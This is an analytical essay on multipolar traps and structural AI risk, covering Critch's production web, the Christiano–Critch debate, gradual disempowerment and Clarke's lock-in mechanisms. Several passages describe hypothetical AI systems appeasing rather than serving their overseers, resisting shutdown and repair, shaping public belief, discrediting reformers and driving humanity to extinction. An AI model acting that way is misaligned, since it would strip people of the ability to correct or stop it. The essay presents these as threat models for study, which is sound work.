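Each firm or country can gain by breaking an agreement not to use a profitable but dangerous system, even if they would all prefer that everyone kept it. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander called such situations multipolar traps. People are competing for something, and one of them finds a way to do better by sacrificing something else they all value. Those who refuse to do the same fall behind or disappear. Eventually all the remaining competitors have made the sacrifice, so none has an advantage and all have lost something they valued.

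Moloch is a god associated with child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg used the name for whatever makes civilisation so cruel in one of his poems. Alexander borrowed it to answer who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. He didn't believe Moloch exists, but he thought that imagining such a being makes it easier to notice that nobody is in charge.

In one of his examples, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food is scarce. Groups that give up art to look for food then lose slightly fewer members in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. Any group that tried to revive it would die out. Arms races are similar. Every country would be as safe as before if they all halved their armies together, but none dares to go first. In a third example, which involves no rivalry, the law of an imaginary country requires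 citizens to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and to join in killing anyone who breaks the law or fails to enforce it. Everyone hates the law but obeys it, because each expects the others to enforce it.

Alexander also asked why life isn't already as bad as it could be, and named four things that limit the traps. He thought new technology could weaken all of them.

| Limit | How it protects people now | How AI could weaken it |
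|---|---|---|
| Spare resources | When there is more than enough for everyone, people can spend time on art or friendship without losing out. | Software that copies itself quickly could multiply until it has used up the surplus. |
| Physical limits | Exhausted and hungry people work badly, so beyond some point cruelty doesn't pay. | Machines need neither food nor sleep. |
| The need to please people | Companies have to attract workers and customers, and politicians have to attract voters. | Machines can replace the workers, who then have no wages to spend as customers. |
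| Coordination | Laws and social norms punish people who break ranks. | Nobody can enforce rules against AI systems more powerful than all the enforcers together. |

The third limit is close to what Kulveit and colleagues later called implicit alignment. Alexander's example was an Ethiopian coffee plantation, which has to pay its pickers enough to keep them, but only until somebody invents a robot that picks more cheaply.

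Alexander did not expect governments to solve the problem for good, because they compete with one another too. He could see only one lasting escape, a superintelligent AI that shared human values and was strong enough to suppress all competition, so his essay about incentives ends with a solution that depends on alignment.

### Two security firms

Suppose two firms police the city, and each firm's owner must decide whether to let its systems suppress complaints. The table gives the owners' yearly profits, with the first owner's profit first.

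| | Second owner is honest | Second owner suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| First owner is honest | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| First owner suppresses | 14, 2 | 5, 5 |

If the second owner is honest, the first earns 14 by suppressing complaints or 10 by being honest. If the second suppresses, the first earns 5 by doing the same or 2 by being honest. Suppression pays better either way, and the second owner faces the same choice, so both suppress and earn 5 each, half of what they would have earned if both had been honest. They may foresee this and regret it, but neither can prevent it alone. A scrupulous buyer of either firm would earn 2 a year and probably lose her district. The payoffs in the table are the same whether or not the firms' software is faithful to the owners.

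The result can change if the owners face each other every year. Each could promise to be honest until the other suppresses, and then to suppress forever. Breaking this arrangement brings an extra 4 this year but costs 5 in every later year. Let δ be what a unit of next year's profit is worth to an owner today, allowing for impatience and for the chance that the contracts end. Honesty is worthwhile if 5δ/(1 − δ) is at least 4, so δ must be at least 4/9, or about 0.44, and most businesses are patient enough for that.

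But the owners have to notice suppression quickly. An owner whose profit drops from 10 to 2 may attribute the drop to better patrols next door. If the owner takes a second year to find out, the cheat collects the extra 4 twice, and δ must be at least 2/3. A known end date is a bigger problem, because if the contracts run for exactly five years, neither owner has anything to lose by suppressing in the fifth. Each therefore expects suppression in the fifth year regardless, which removes the reason to be honest in the fourth, and so on back to the first. An honest owner who has been cheated also may not be around to retaliate, because the council gives the worst performer's district to a rival every year.

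The council could instead impose a fine. If auditors catch every case, a fine of 6 reduces the profit from suppression to 8 against an honest rival and to −1 against a dishonest one, so both owners do better by being honest. If auditors catch only half the cases, the same fine costs an owner 3 on average, and suppression against an honest rival still earns 11. Honesty is more profitable whatever the rival does only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than 4. A fine of just over 8 is enough if auditors catch half the cases, but if they catch one in ten, it must be over 40, which is more than four years of honest profit. A firm might go bankrupt before paying that. A smaller average fine, such as 3.5, makes suppression worthwhile only against an honest rival, so one owner may cheat while the other stays honest.

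The table doesn't include the residents. If the owners earned 12 each when both suppressed, they would no longer be in a trap, but the residents would be just as badly off. An agreement between the owners would then be a conspiracy against the public. Better coordination protects people only if they, or someone who answers to them, take part in it.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story in which this kind of competition affects a whole economy. Technology companies begin selling software that studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct staff and even settle some staff disputes, so it takes over most of the managers' work. Firms that keep human managers fall behind.

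The most automated firms negotiate faster and make more deals, and they increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities join with factories whose robots can build almost anything to form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One company develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers have left with generous retirement packages.

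People have little to complain about at first, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Each company roughly maximises production in its own industry, but its real objectives are huge networks of numbers that nobody can read, tuned to produce good business results in the early days. The companies find human banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts don't help, because antitrust cases depend on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices.

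Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

Critch then told other versions of the story, all of which end with human extinction. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. In a much faster version, automated organisations trading in a new digital currency give people free houses in the first year and begin covering the Earth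 with factories in the second.

### Patterns that survive a change of cast

Critch called the pattern these versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it persists whichever agents carry out its parts. He compared it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look at something, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. It may be easier to keep one walker away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere than by persuading that person to leave the group.

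Critch argued that a process this robust probably has a control loop that corrects departures from it. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure, which eliminates slower ways of producing things whether managers or engineers are replaced first. In the city, the loop is the yearly transfer of the worst performer's district, which has the same effect no matter who owns the firms or writes their software.

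Another of Critch's stories, outside markets, involves two countries that build AI systems to detect an attack and threaten to answer any attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. It makes little difference whether the retaliation is automatic or human officers order it after reading the false alarm. Better detectors would make the malfunction less likely, but it led to war only because the countries relied on threats to deter each other.

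Critch concluded from this that aligning or shutting down one system or company would not be enough, since another could take its place. Doing so might even be harder than changing the rules they all operate under. He therefore wanted researchers to look for control loops and find ways to weaken them, for instance by reducing the pressure to produce or giving companies more cooperative ways to deal with one another. Such work is part of mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce a good result. He complained that few of the technical researchers who worried about extinction were also studying group behaviour. Many other researchers were, including those who train several AI systems together and watch alliances or overuse of shared resources emerge.

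He called the two approaches complementary, like chemistry and biology as descriptions of the human body, and thought both arguably necessary, so he was not asking anyone to abandon work on individual systems. He was more concerned with what an additional researcher should work on. In the comments, he argued that large technology companies already try hard to make AI do what they want, so an extra person would achieve more by working on how those companies, and countries, could bargain with one another.

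Whittlestone and her co-author consider Critch's concept essentially the same as the avalanche comparison, in which the steepness of the slope matters more than who sets off the snow. Critch thought that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had paid too little attention to what keeps a dangerous structure in place. Identifying this is a useful addition to the idea of structural risk because it shows what to change. A council that knows it has a structural problem can't fix it until it identifies what sustains the problem, such as the yearly transfer of districts, which it can then abolish.

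### How much do the agents matter?

Critch's versions differ in which jobs disappear first, what the banks do and how quickly everything happens, but the AI systems have similar goals in all of them. He also wrote all the endings himself, so their similarity is weak evidence that a real economy would reach the same outcome however it started.

The two-firm game suggests that a process can be indifferent to any one agent and still depend on what the agents have in common. Replacing one owner with a scrupulous one achieves nothing, while replacing both would solve the problem. Critch himself listed giving all agents strong preferences against human extinction as a natural remedy. (Christiano replied that the companies in the story must already be misaligned with their own shareholders.)

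*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the 2014 essay, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and suggests that the outcome might change if they were only 95 per cent selfish. In the game, a little concern for the rival doesn't change it. An owner who values each unit of the rival's profit at 0.05 still prefers suppression, by 14.1 to 10.5, and would be honest with an honest rival only if that value were at least 0.5. But a little concern for residents could be enough, because there are many more of them than rivals. If one firm's suppression causes residents losses of 100 in the same units, an owner who gives those losses a weight of 0.05 counts them as a loss of 5, which is more than the firm can gain from suppression, whatever the rival does.

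So slight decency can be enough when the harm to others is large. It is less reliable when decent people have to compete with ruthless ones, because the decent owner still earns 2 while her rival earns 14. Decency also has to influence the actual decisions. A human dispatcher might refuse to discourage a frightened caller, but software that replaces the dispatcher will refuse only if somebody has designed it to.

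### Competition as protection

Competition can also keep firms honest. If the council rewards a firm for exposing a rival's tricks, each owner has to worry about the other. Giving every district to a single firm, to end the trap, would leave it no rival to undercut. But this wouldn't correct the proxy, because the firm would still earn more when people report fewer crimes, and it would have no competitor with a reason to expose it. Critch acknowledged that some robust processes are good, and cited policy research that found historical precedents for races to the top and to the middle as well as to the bottom.

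Many institutions have also held up better than a theory of traps would suggest. Alexander described science as stuck with poor statistical methods, because a researcher who is alone in adopting stricter ones gets fewer striking results. *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), another reply to his essay, points out that scientists did cooperate to challenge those methods, and that standards improved. It adds that governments are often corrupt but seldom take most of a country's wealth.

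A reader of Alexander's essay suggested how science could improve without everyone changing at once. Any scientist can praise colleagues whose methods are slightly stricter than average and criticise those whose methods are laxer. This requires little sacrifice from the scientist and gradually shifts the advantage towards careful work. But it requires people who can recognise careful work, and the boards in Critch's story can no longer judge what their companies do.

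Readers also questioned how strong competition would be in the production web. One objected that Critch assumed much of the economy would always make the most efficient change, when large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. The same reader still thought the essay was among the most important on AI risk, because it shows that a catastrophe can happen without an agent taking over the world. Another disagreed, writing that the biggest problems do involve agents and that the essay distracted from them. A third observed that the slow versions of the scenario require people to keep failing to coordinate for a long time, even when they have the opportunity and good reasons to shut the systems down. This reader knew of no exact historical parallel but thought the response to COVID-19 and the years before the Second World War came close.

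### A trap that countries escaped

Manufacturers once widely used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans, but these chemicals damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. A country that gave up CFCs alone would have paid the full cost and received only a small part of the benefit, while its producers lost customers to foreign competitors.

In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals in stages. The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, so refusing to join became expensive. Poorer countries received more time to comply and, later, money to help them do so. Every UN member state has since joined, countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

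Alexander described the essential ingredients of government as agreements and a way to enforce them. The Montreal Protocol supplied both without a world government. In the two-firm game, its trade restrictions would correspond to a fine, and its payments to poorer countries would raise the profit from honesty. Cheating was still possible, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery became public.

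The treaty had advantages that an agreement on AI might lack. A fairly small number of companies made most CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Scientists could also detect the chemicals in the air far from any factory. A company that replaces its managers with software leaves no such trace, and it might lose customers if it switched to a slower substitute. Still, the case shows that many countries can escape a trap together while each continues to pursue its own interests.

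### What keeps the process going?

The negotiators in Montreal knew who made CFCs, why buyers wanted them and what would make stopping affordable. "Competitive pressure to produce" is much vaguer about what sustains the process. It could describe a price war between factories or a government's fear of falling behind a rival, which would need different remedies.

One reader asked Critch for a detailed study of a single robust agent-agnostic process, covering its cause, the empirical evidence that it exists and its effect on different scenarios. The reader also wondered whether the pressure to produce was just one of several connected factors, including the push towards easily measured goals and weak incentives to reflect on how to use powerful AI. Critch replied to other points in the comment but not to these.

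Critch also drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups whose members share the same values can coordinate better than groups with mixed values. He thought the parts of each society devoted to production might therefore cooperate so well that they overwhelmed the societies that created them. Christiano asked for a concrete example, using American and Chinese companies that make the same product. He argued that a company that gave its know-how to foreign competitors would do worse than one that sold it, so he couldn't see why competition would favour giving it away. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is plausible, but companies already make such deals, and the example doesn't explain why their owners would lose control of them.

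Critch later gave a different reason for expecting the outcome. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he wrote that industries able to sustain an economy without humans would probably be automated step by step, and that humanity would die out as a result. He expected this because a growing and increasingly powerful share of people would be "okay with that". In a multipolar trap, by contrast, nobody wants the outcome. If some of the most powerful people accept it, an agreement among them may not prevent it, and their aims help explain it.

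His proposed remedy still works through incentives. He wants to preserve industries that care specifically for people, such as medicine, and make sure they profit from AI. Their owners would then have a commercial interest in laws that keep people alive and well. A hospital company can automate nearly all its work and still need patients, although it also needs somebody to pay for their care.

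## Would it still happen if every AI system did what its user wanted?

Christiano thought that making AI systems intent-aligned, so that they do what their users want, would be enough to avoid the production web, the self-sustaining economy of automated companies in Critch's 2021 story. Critch thought people could still lose control. If Christiano is right, Critch's proposals for changing incentives are much less urgent, and "misalignment" describes these scenarios well. If people would lose control even with every system intent-aligned, something else must be the cause.

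### The exchange between Christiano and Critch

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, commented under Critch's essay that the AI systems in the story seemed misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they didn't serve their own users' goals. Critch asked her to point to one decision that showed this, and offered to explain how a well-aligned system could have made the same decision.

Christiano didn't see where an aligned firm would end up using its resources against its shareholders' interests, since it would also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains why firms produce and invest a great deal, but not what they do with the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, aligned systems should put as much effort into securing them as into building factories. He also wondered why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board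 where things were heading.

Critch answered with the example of a company whose AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly, so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without meeting. The system warns that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law may hinder. The system has followed its instructions throughout, but the company has still drifted away from what the directors care about.

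Christiano considered this system plainly misaligned. It keeps people happy with each decision while drifting further from what they really want, which he called "a paradigm example" of misalignment. An assistant that takes its employer's property and won't give it back is misaligned, even if the employer could have prevented this by checking every day.

Critch and Christiano disagreed partly about the word "alignment". Critch treated it as a matter of degree and warned against rounding "nearly perfect" up to "perfect", since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. This is alarming if a single bad decision can be fatal. But a system that gets one decision in 10,000 wrong makes about a hundred mistakes in a million decisions, which may be tolerable if people can correct them. Christiano was happy to talk about degrees, but he thought the systems in the story were *very*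 misaligned, because they knew of options that would be much better for their owners and didn't care.

Another commenter suggested that the dispute depends on how hard the board's corrections are to make. If one team can make them in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and competition is to blame when the company skips them. If they take a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected corrections to become much harder as AI improves, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive market.

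### What does it cost to care about people?

Critch also argued that organisations that want only to acquire more resources tend to beat those that want something else, such as good relationships between parents and children. Christiano thought they would gain ground extremely slowly. He estimated that if people on average reinvest 99 per cent of their income and one person reinvests only 95 per cent, that person's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (In the simplest model, where the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction of income saved, the fall is nearer a third.) He saw no great disadvantage in caring about people, because keeping them safe and maintaining their current quality of life would take only a small part of such an economy.

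In the same simple model, someone who spends half of their income becomes about 100 times richer, but their share of the world's wealth falls to about a hundredth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment. Christiano's calculation is therefore a better argument that people could remain comfortable than that they would remain influential. It also applies only to people who start with some wealth and whose property is secure. Christiano pointed out that taxes and wars usually redistribute wealth much faster than differences in saving do.

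Critch then described two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares more about efficiency forms within one of them. The change is too subtle to alarm anyone in charge, but it makes that culture more productive. To keep up, the other culture allows a similar group to grow. Each small advantage escapes regulation, and together these advantages put people who don't care about human survival in charge. Critch specified that these people's technology is aligned with them, so the problem is what they want.

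Christiano asked why this group would outcompete people who care about human flourishing but also invest for the future. Critch replied that the easiest way for such people to gain influence may be to invest in the efficient group or copy it. Christiano agreed that the group would have an advantage by then, but he still didn't see how it had got ahead in the first place. They also disagreed about whether production-minded companies would cooperate across borders. The exchange ended after Critch said he planned to write a new post about the main confusions. He had already used Christiano's vocabulary to sum up his view that the production web as a whole is misaligned with human culture, while each part is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it keep running.

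### Three versions of the security firm

Both men could be right about different cases. In each version below, one of the city's security firms suppresses complaints, and residents see the same record-low crime figures and the same burglaries.

| Version | What the owner wants | What the AI system does | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobedient system | Honest work | Suppresses complaints against her wishes | Misalignment |
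| Dishonest owner | The contract, by any means | Suppresses complaints because she wants it to | Misuse, which the contract encourages |
| Trapped owners | Honest work, but none of them can afford it alone | Warns its owner, then suppresses complaints on her orders | Structural risk |

Christiano's argument fits the disobedient system. The owner would stop the system if she knew what it was doing, and a system that did what she wanted wouldn't do it. If its developers trained it on the number of reports, this is outer misalignment. The market won't necessarily supply a better system, though. Christiano expected many customers to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that appear to do a good job and pass the best audits people can follow. And if other firms are also suppressing complaints, an owner who repairs her system may be unable to afford to run it honestly, which makes her a trapped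 owner.

If the owner is dishonest, better intent alignment makes things worse, because the system gets better at doing what she wants. Nothing forces her to cheat, and "misuse" describes what she does well if she is an exception. But if the council's contract keeps rewarding owners like her and driving out honest ones, replacing her won't help for long, and the cause is structural.

A company can also harm its owners while doing what they officially want. A commenter on Critch's essay gave the example of a firm that raises its share price by poisoning the area where one of its shareholders lives, which leaves her worse off despite the gain. Christiano could reply that a system that understood her would not poison her. But most of the firm's shareholders live elsewhere, so a system that served them as a group might still do it.

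The trapped owners are in the two-firm game described earlier, where both firms suppress complaints although they would earn more if both were honest. Faithful software alone doesn't change their payoffs, so Critch's label fits, but aligned AI might still help them both become honest. Kosoy suggested that people could leave the design of cooperative AI to AI systems that are already aligned. Another commenter asked why Critch's automated chief executives wouldn't propose an agreement to their boards and then negotiate it with other companies.

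In the game, honesty lasts only if the owners are patient enough and notice cheating quickly. If the firms' AI systems could inspect each other's records and respond within a month, the owners would only have to care enough about next month's profit, as almost any owner does. They would still need to know that the records were complete, the law would have to allow the agreement, and the council would have to stop taking a district away from one of the firms every year.

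Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that either better alignment or better coordination would make Critch's story and Christiano's 2021 story much less plausible. His point applies to stories in which everyone loses, including the owners. It doesn't cover the dishonest owner, whose system is aligned and who doesn't need to coordinate with anyone, although the residents lose just as much.

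In a footnote to his 2020 essay, Clarke worried that Part I of Christiano's 2019 story could happen even if researchers had solved intent alignment. He left the idea for another time, and the essay assumes that they haven't solved it. The dishonest owner and the trapped owners show how it could happen. Christiano introduced Part I as a consequence of failing to solve intent alignment, so strictly speaking this would be a different scenario with the same symptoms.

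### Serving every user and still drifting

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from human interests even when each AI system does what it was asked to do. They think this may be harder to prevent than AI systems pursuing openly harmful goals. Suppose a company asks its system to cut costs, a ministry asks for faster decisions, and a political party asks for more persuasive leaflets. If all three systems do as asked, the company needs fewer workers, the ministry fewer clerks and the party fewer volunteers. People in those roles then have less leverage, although nobody asked for that.

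The answer also depends on what "aligned" means. A participant in the online debate about these ideas wrote that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment don't depend on misalignment, if an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. If "aligned" instead means that a system does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, then solving alignment would solve the problem. But that goal is far more ambitious than intent alignment, and the city's security firms have no commercial reason to pay for it.

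Several writers share the view that obedient systems are not enough. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a response to the 2025 paper, describes a vicious cycle in which people voluntarily hand over more and more power. It expects this even in worlds that have survived the other dangers of AI, and finds no good solution among the proposals so far. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, see the main risk in AI's power to amplify human conflicts and contradictions, which slower institutions have so far kept from causing collapse. (By "structural" they mostly mean patterns that language models learn from human behaviour, such as coercive bargaining.)

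An older essay, *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk*, goes further, arguing that solving intent alignment first could increase the danger. The people who control aligned systems would have different intentions, and their new power would help them resist later attempts to align AI with society's values. In the city example, a dishonest owner would use her excellent software to lobby against a better contract.

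*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is much more sceptical. It argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so giving decisions to aligned AI could be very good and might even increase people's control over what happens to them. Someone who hires a good lawyer, for example, makes fewer legal decisions but has more influence over how the case ends. The essay also suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerge, and guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. But the lawyer comparison works only while clients can dismiss the lawyer, and the 2025 paper is largely about how people could lose that ability.

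### Would aligned advisers prevent it?

Carl Shulman argued in the comments under Critch's essay that if AI systems are honest and capable, people can ask them where things are heading. He pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced over $54 trillion of a world economy of more than $130 trillion, and that an even smaller group dominated computing. These governments regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Aligned AI advisers would tell their leaders that uncontrolled AI was going to kill everyone, including the leaders. Since so few governments would have to agree, Shulman expected them to be able to stop it.

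Shulman thought it possible but unlikely that the United States and China would knowingly take enormous risks despite such advice. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single system.

Another commenter asked what would happen if the advisers meant well but were bad at strategy. Military AI systems might persuade their governments to threaten automatic retaliation, and a war could then start too quickly for anyone to stop. The reply was that governments were unlikely to hand such decisions over completely to systems that incompetent, and that a capable adviser should be able to forecast the risk. The commenter thought leaders might still overrate a system that had done well in other fields, especially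 if they were rushing to keep up with a rival.

Critics of the 2025 paper have made similar arguments. One expected people to ask AI systems where various forms of government would lead, and to choose a different one if the answer was total disempowerment. The critic conceded that people would be in trouble if every AI system served an organisation's mission instead of a person. An opponent of this view asked who would put the question to the AI systems, and doubted that leaders who put their citizens' influence first would keep power for long. The opponent also imagined an adviser that confirms the danger and says only a massive reform of government would help, but can't advise on how to force one because that would be illegal.

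So it matters a great deal who has the advisers. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects governments to keep the most capable models for themselves, because they won't want citizens to have AI that can organise an effective protest. Ordinary people would then have honest advisers, but weaker ones than the state has.

Even giving everyone an equally capable adviser might not help. Suppose a resident of the city, the owner of a security firm and the leader of the council each have one. The resident's adviser explains that the crime figures are false and that her complaint will go nowhere. The owner's adviser tells her that her firm would lose the district if it did honest work. The council leader wants to win the next election on his record of falling crime, so his adviser helps him present the figures. All three get accurate advice that serves their own aims, and complaints still go unanswered.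 Unless the resident's vote can remove the council leader, she understands her position better but can't act on what she has learned.

A warning is most useful to people who would suffer from the outcome and can change it. Shulman's argument is strong for extinction, which would kill the people in charge too. It is weaker for a slow loss of influence, which may do powerful people little harm and could even benefit them. A participant in the debate about the 2025 paper pointed out that climate change is a closer comparison here. Scientists have described its consequences in detail, but governments have still done too little, partly because much of the harm falls on other people or comes later.

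Kulveit and colleagues do see a use for aligned AI. Their proposed remedies include AI delegates that would represent a person's interests faithfully and keep up with a fast-moving economy, as well as better tools for forecasting and bargaining. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* was unsure whether they expected most people never to get a faithful representative, even if the technology existed, or expected people to lose influence even if everyone had one and kept control of their property. They leaned toward the second view.

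That stronger claim is difficult to defend. If every resident had a capable delegate and secure assets, the delegates could negotiate with the council, compare burglary records and pool money for a lawsuit. Some residents would bargain badly, but it is hard to see how all of them could lose to AI systems with goals that no human shares. A critic of Kulveit and colleagues asked for a simple scenario, plausible at every step, in which power ends up with such systems and not with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. If nobody can supply one, the main danger from AI that does what its user wants is that a few people will use it to rule everyone else.

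The claim that most people won't have such delegates in time is easier to defend. Another participant in the debate argued that AI advisers would be little use in political struggles until they were good enough to disempower most people. By then, companies and governments could be using equally capable systems to replace the workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation they now need, and local councils might no longer need residents' taxes.

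## What would make the loss of influence permanent?

Suppose the city's residents have lived with false crime figures for years and have lost most of their influence over the council. This is bad, but cities can recover from bad governments, and a loss of influence that people can reverse is not an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence, and they must permanently lack any realistic way to restore it. Depending heavily on AI doesn't prove that either condition holds.

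The choice between "misalignment" and "structural risk" should therefore probably depend on what stops people from regaining control. If AI systems stop them, the catastrophe depends on what those systems are trying to do, and "misalignment" fits. If rivals, lobbyists or lost skills are enough to stop them, people could be just as stuck with obedient systems.

An explanation of permanent loss has to show that recovery keeps getting harder, not only that it is hard. If people have a 5 per cent chance each year of recovering their influence, they will probably wait more than a decade, but the chance that they are still stuck after a century is below 1 per cent. If the chance instead starts at 5 per cent and halves every ten years, because people forget how to run things or lose their remaining bargaining power, the chance that they never recover is about 36 per cent.

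### Five obstacles to recovery

Christiano's 2019 essay said little about why people couldn't repair the damage later. Clarke tried to fill this gap in 2020 with five mechanisms that could cause lock-in, an irreversible state.

| Mechanism | How it could work in the city | Label it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | A firm that returns to honest work loses its district before anyone notices that the streets are safer. | Structural risk |
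| Regulatory capture | Owners who profit from the contract pay lobbyists to defend it. | Structural risk, with some misuse |
| Real ambiguity | Every published figure looks good, and critics can point only to a vague unease. | Mostly structural risk, though misaligned systems may produce the figures |
| Dependency and lost skills | The police academy closed years ago, and nobody remembers how to run a patrol. | Structural risk |
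| Opposition by AI systems | The systems resist a shutdown because crime reports would rise without them. | Misalignment |

The incentives are those of a multipolar trap. Regulatory capture is another problem, and Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019. Ambiguity makes both problems worse, because people who disagree about whether something is wrong won't agree to put resources into fixing it. It also favours the status quo, because defenders of the system can cite data, and it is easier to argue about things that have been measured.

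To illustrate dependency, Clarke imagined research showing that using electricity will eventually make humanity's future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid, and some would try to discredit the research, but hardly anyone would give up electricity. With AI, people would also lose skills. Once AI systems do most of the work of doctors and lawyers, closing the medical and law schools would save money, but after a generation nobody could take the work back.

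Opposition by AI systems could be quiet or open. The systems could become so good at improving their figures, and perhaps at shaping what people believe, that fewer and fewer people see a problem. They could also openly resist repairs because a repair would lower their scores, at least for a while. How far they would go depends on how general they are. A policing system that only tries to minimise complaints before the end of each day would gain nothing from a ten-year campaign to convince the public that complaining is pointless, but it might offer a caller better protection in exchange for not filing a complaint. A more general system could cut funding for research into better objectives or discredit the leaders of a reform movement.

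Clarke used the first three rows of the table to explain why people would put off a repair, and dependency and opposition to explain why they could never make one. Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay, also considered those two the main reasons to expect lock-in. Most of the mechanisms are structural, but the two that matter most for permanence support different labels.

### Three precedents

Clarke looked for these mechanisms in history. With climate change, energy companies gained from burning fossil fuels, five oil companies spent €251 million on lobbying the EU over about a decade, and scientists took until the 1990s to agree on the cause. All this delayed action until some of the damage was irreversible. But that damage is irreversible because of how the climate works, not because of any social mechanism.

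The agricultural revolution is a better precedent for lock-in without an opponent. Early farmers suffered more epidemics and physical strain than hunter-gatherers, and many researchers think they also ate worse. But farming communities grew larger and displaced their neighbours. After a few generations, they had too many people to live by hunting and had probably forgotten many of the skills, so nobody had to stop them from going back. Clarke argues that this may have made life worse for thousands of years, though that is still not permanent.

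Clarke thought the closest precedent to Christiano's Part I was the colonisation of New Zealand, where the Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769. On his account, the British offered guns and metal tools for land, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars with tribes that had them. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. Once established, the British broke land agreements, confiscated more land under an 1863 act, and fought wars to keep control. By 1872 they had a large say in the country's future.

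The comparison is imperfect because the British had their own aims from the beginning and an empire behind them, so the case resembles a takeover by a rival at least as much as a gradual drift. The treaty's Māori text also conceded less authority to the Crown than the English text did, so the chiefs didn't simply make a bad bargain. Nor was the loss wholly permanent. Since 1975 a tribunal has heard Māori claims against the Crown, and later settlements have returned some land and money. This is a small part of what the Māori lost, but they won it by persuading the institutions of the society that had displaced them. In an economy run by systems that optimize only their metrics, people might have nobody to persuade.

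The mechanisms worked in all three precedents, so we can't tell from them how often such mechanisms fail. Clarke called the precedents far from decisive and suggested looking for counterexamples. The phase-out of CFCs is one, because governments acted despite lobbying by producers and years of scientific dispute. But an affordable substitute was available, and the governments faced no resistance from machines.

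### Does permanence require AI that seeks power?

In a later online discussion, a reader who admired Clarke's essay argued that it had not explained how "you get what you measure", a common name for Part I, could become an existential catastrophe on its own. The reader asked whether any of the five mechanisms could make a catastrophe from misaligned AI permanent without AI systems that seek power, and found none:

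- Short-term incentives and ambiguity cause trouble now, but the reader saw no reason for them to become much worse over hundreds of years.
- Regulatory capture could entrench the bad values of the companies that control AI. But then the problem is the companies, and intent alignment would not solve it.
- Dependency makes it hard to give up AI, but people only need to fix it. Banning social media would be very difficult, whereas YouTube has already changed its recommendation system, which once maximised clicks, to learn from users' feedback.
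- Opposition by AI systems could make the damage permanent, but it is a form of power-seeking.

The reader concluded that Part I belongs under power-seeking AI and is not a separate threat. Christiano agreed about the catastrophic versions of Part I. He thought bad proxies might also make AI less useful for slow problems such as improving government, but he saw this as a missed opportunity, much like the failures of an education system.

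The argument is strong against anyone who treats Part I as a separate kind of *misalignment*, but weaker on permanence, because it considers only obstacles caused by misaligned AI. That excludes regulatory capture, even though a company that used AI to entrench itself forever would leave everyone else just as powerless. The claim that incentives won't get worse over the centuries is also questionable. If people lose leverage as AI replaces their work, they may be unable in fifty years to overcome an obstacle that they could overcome today.

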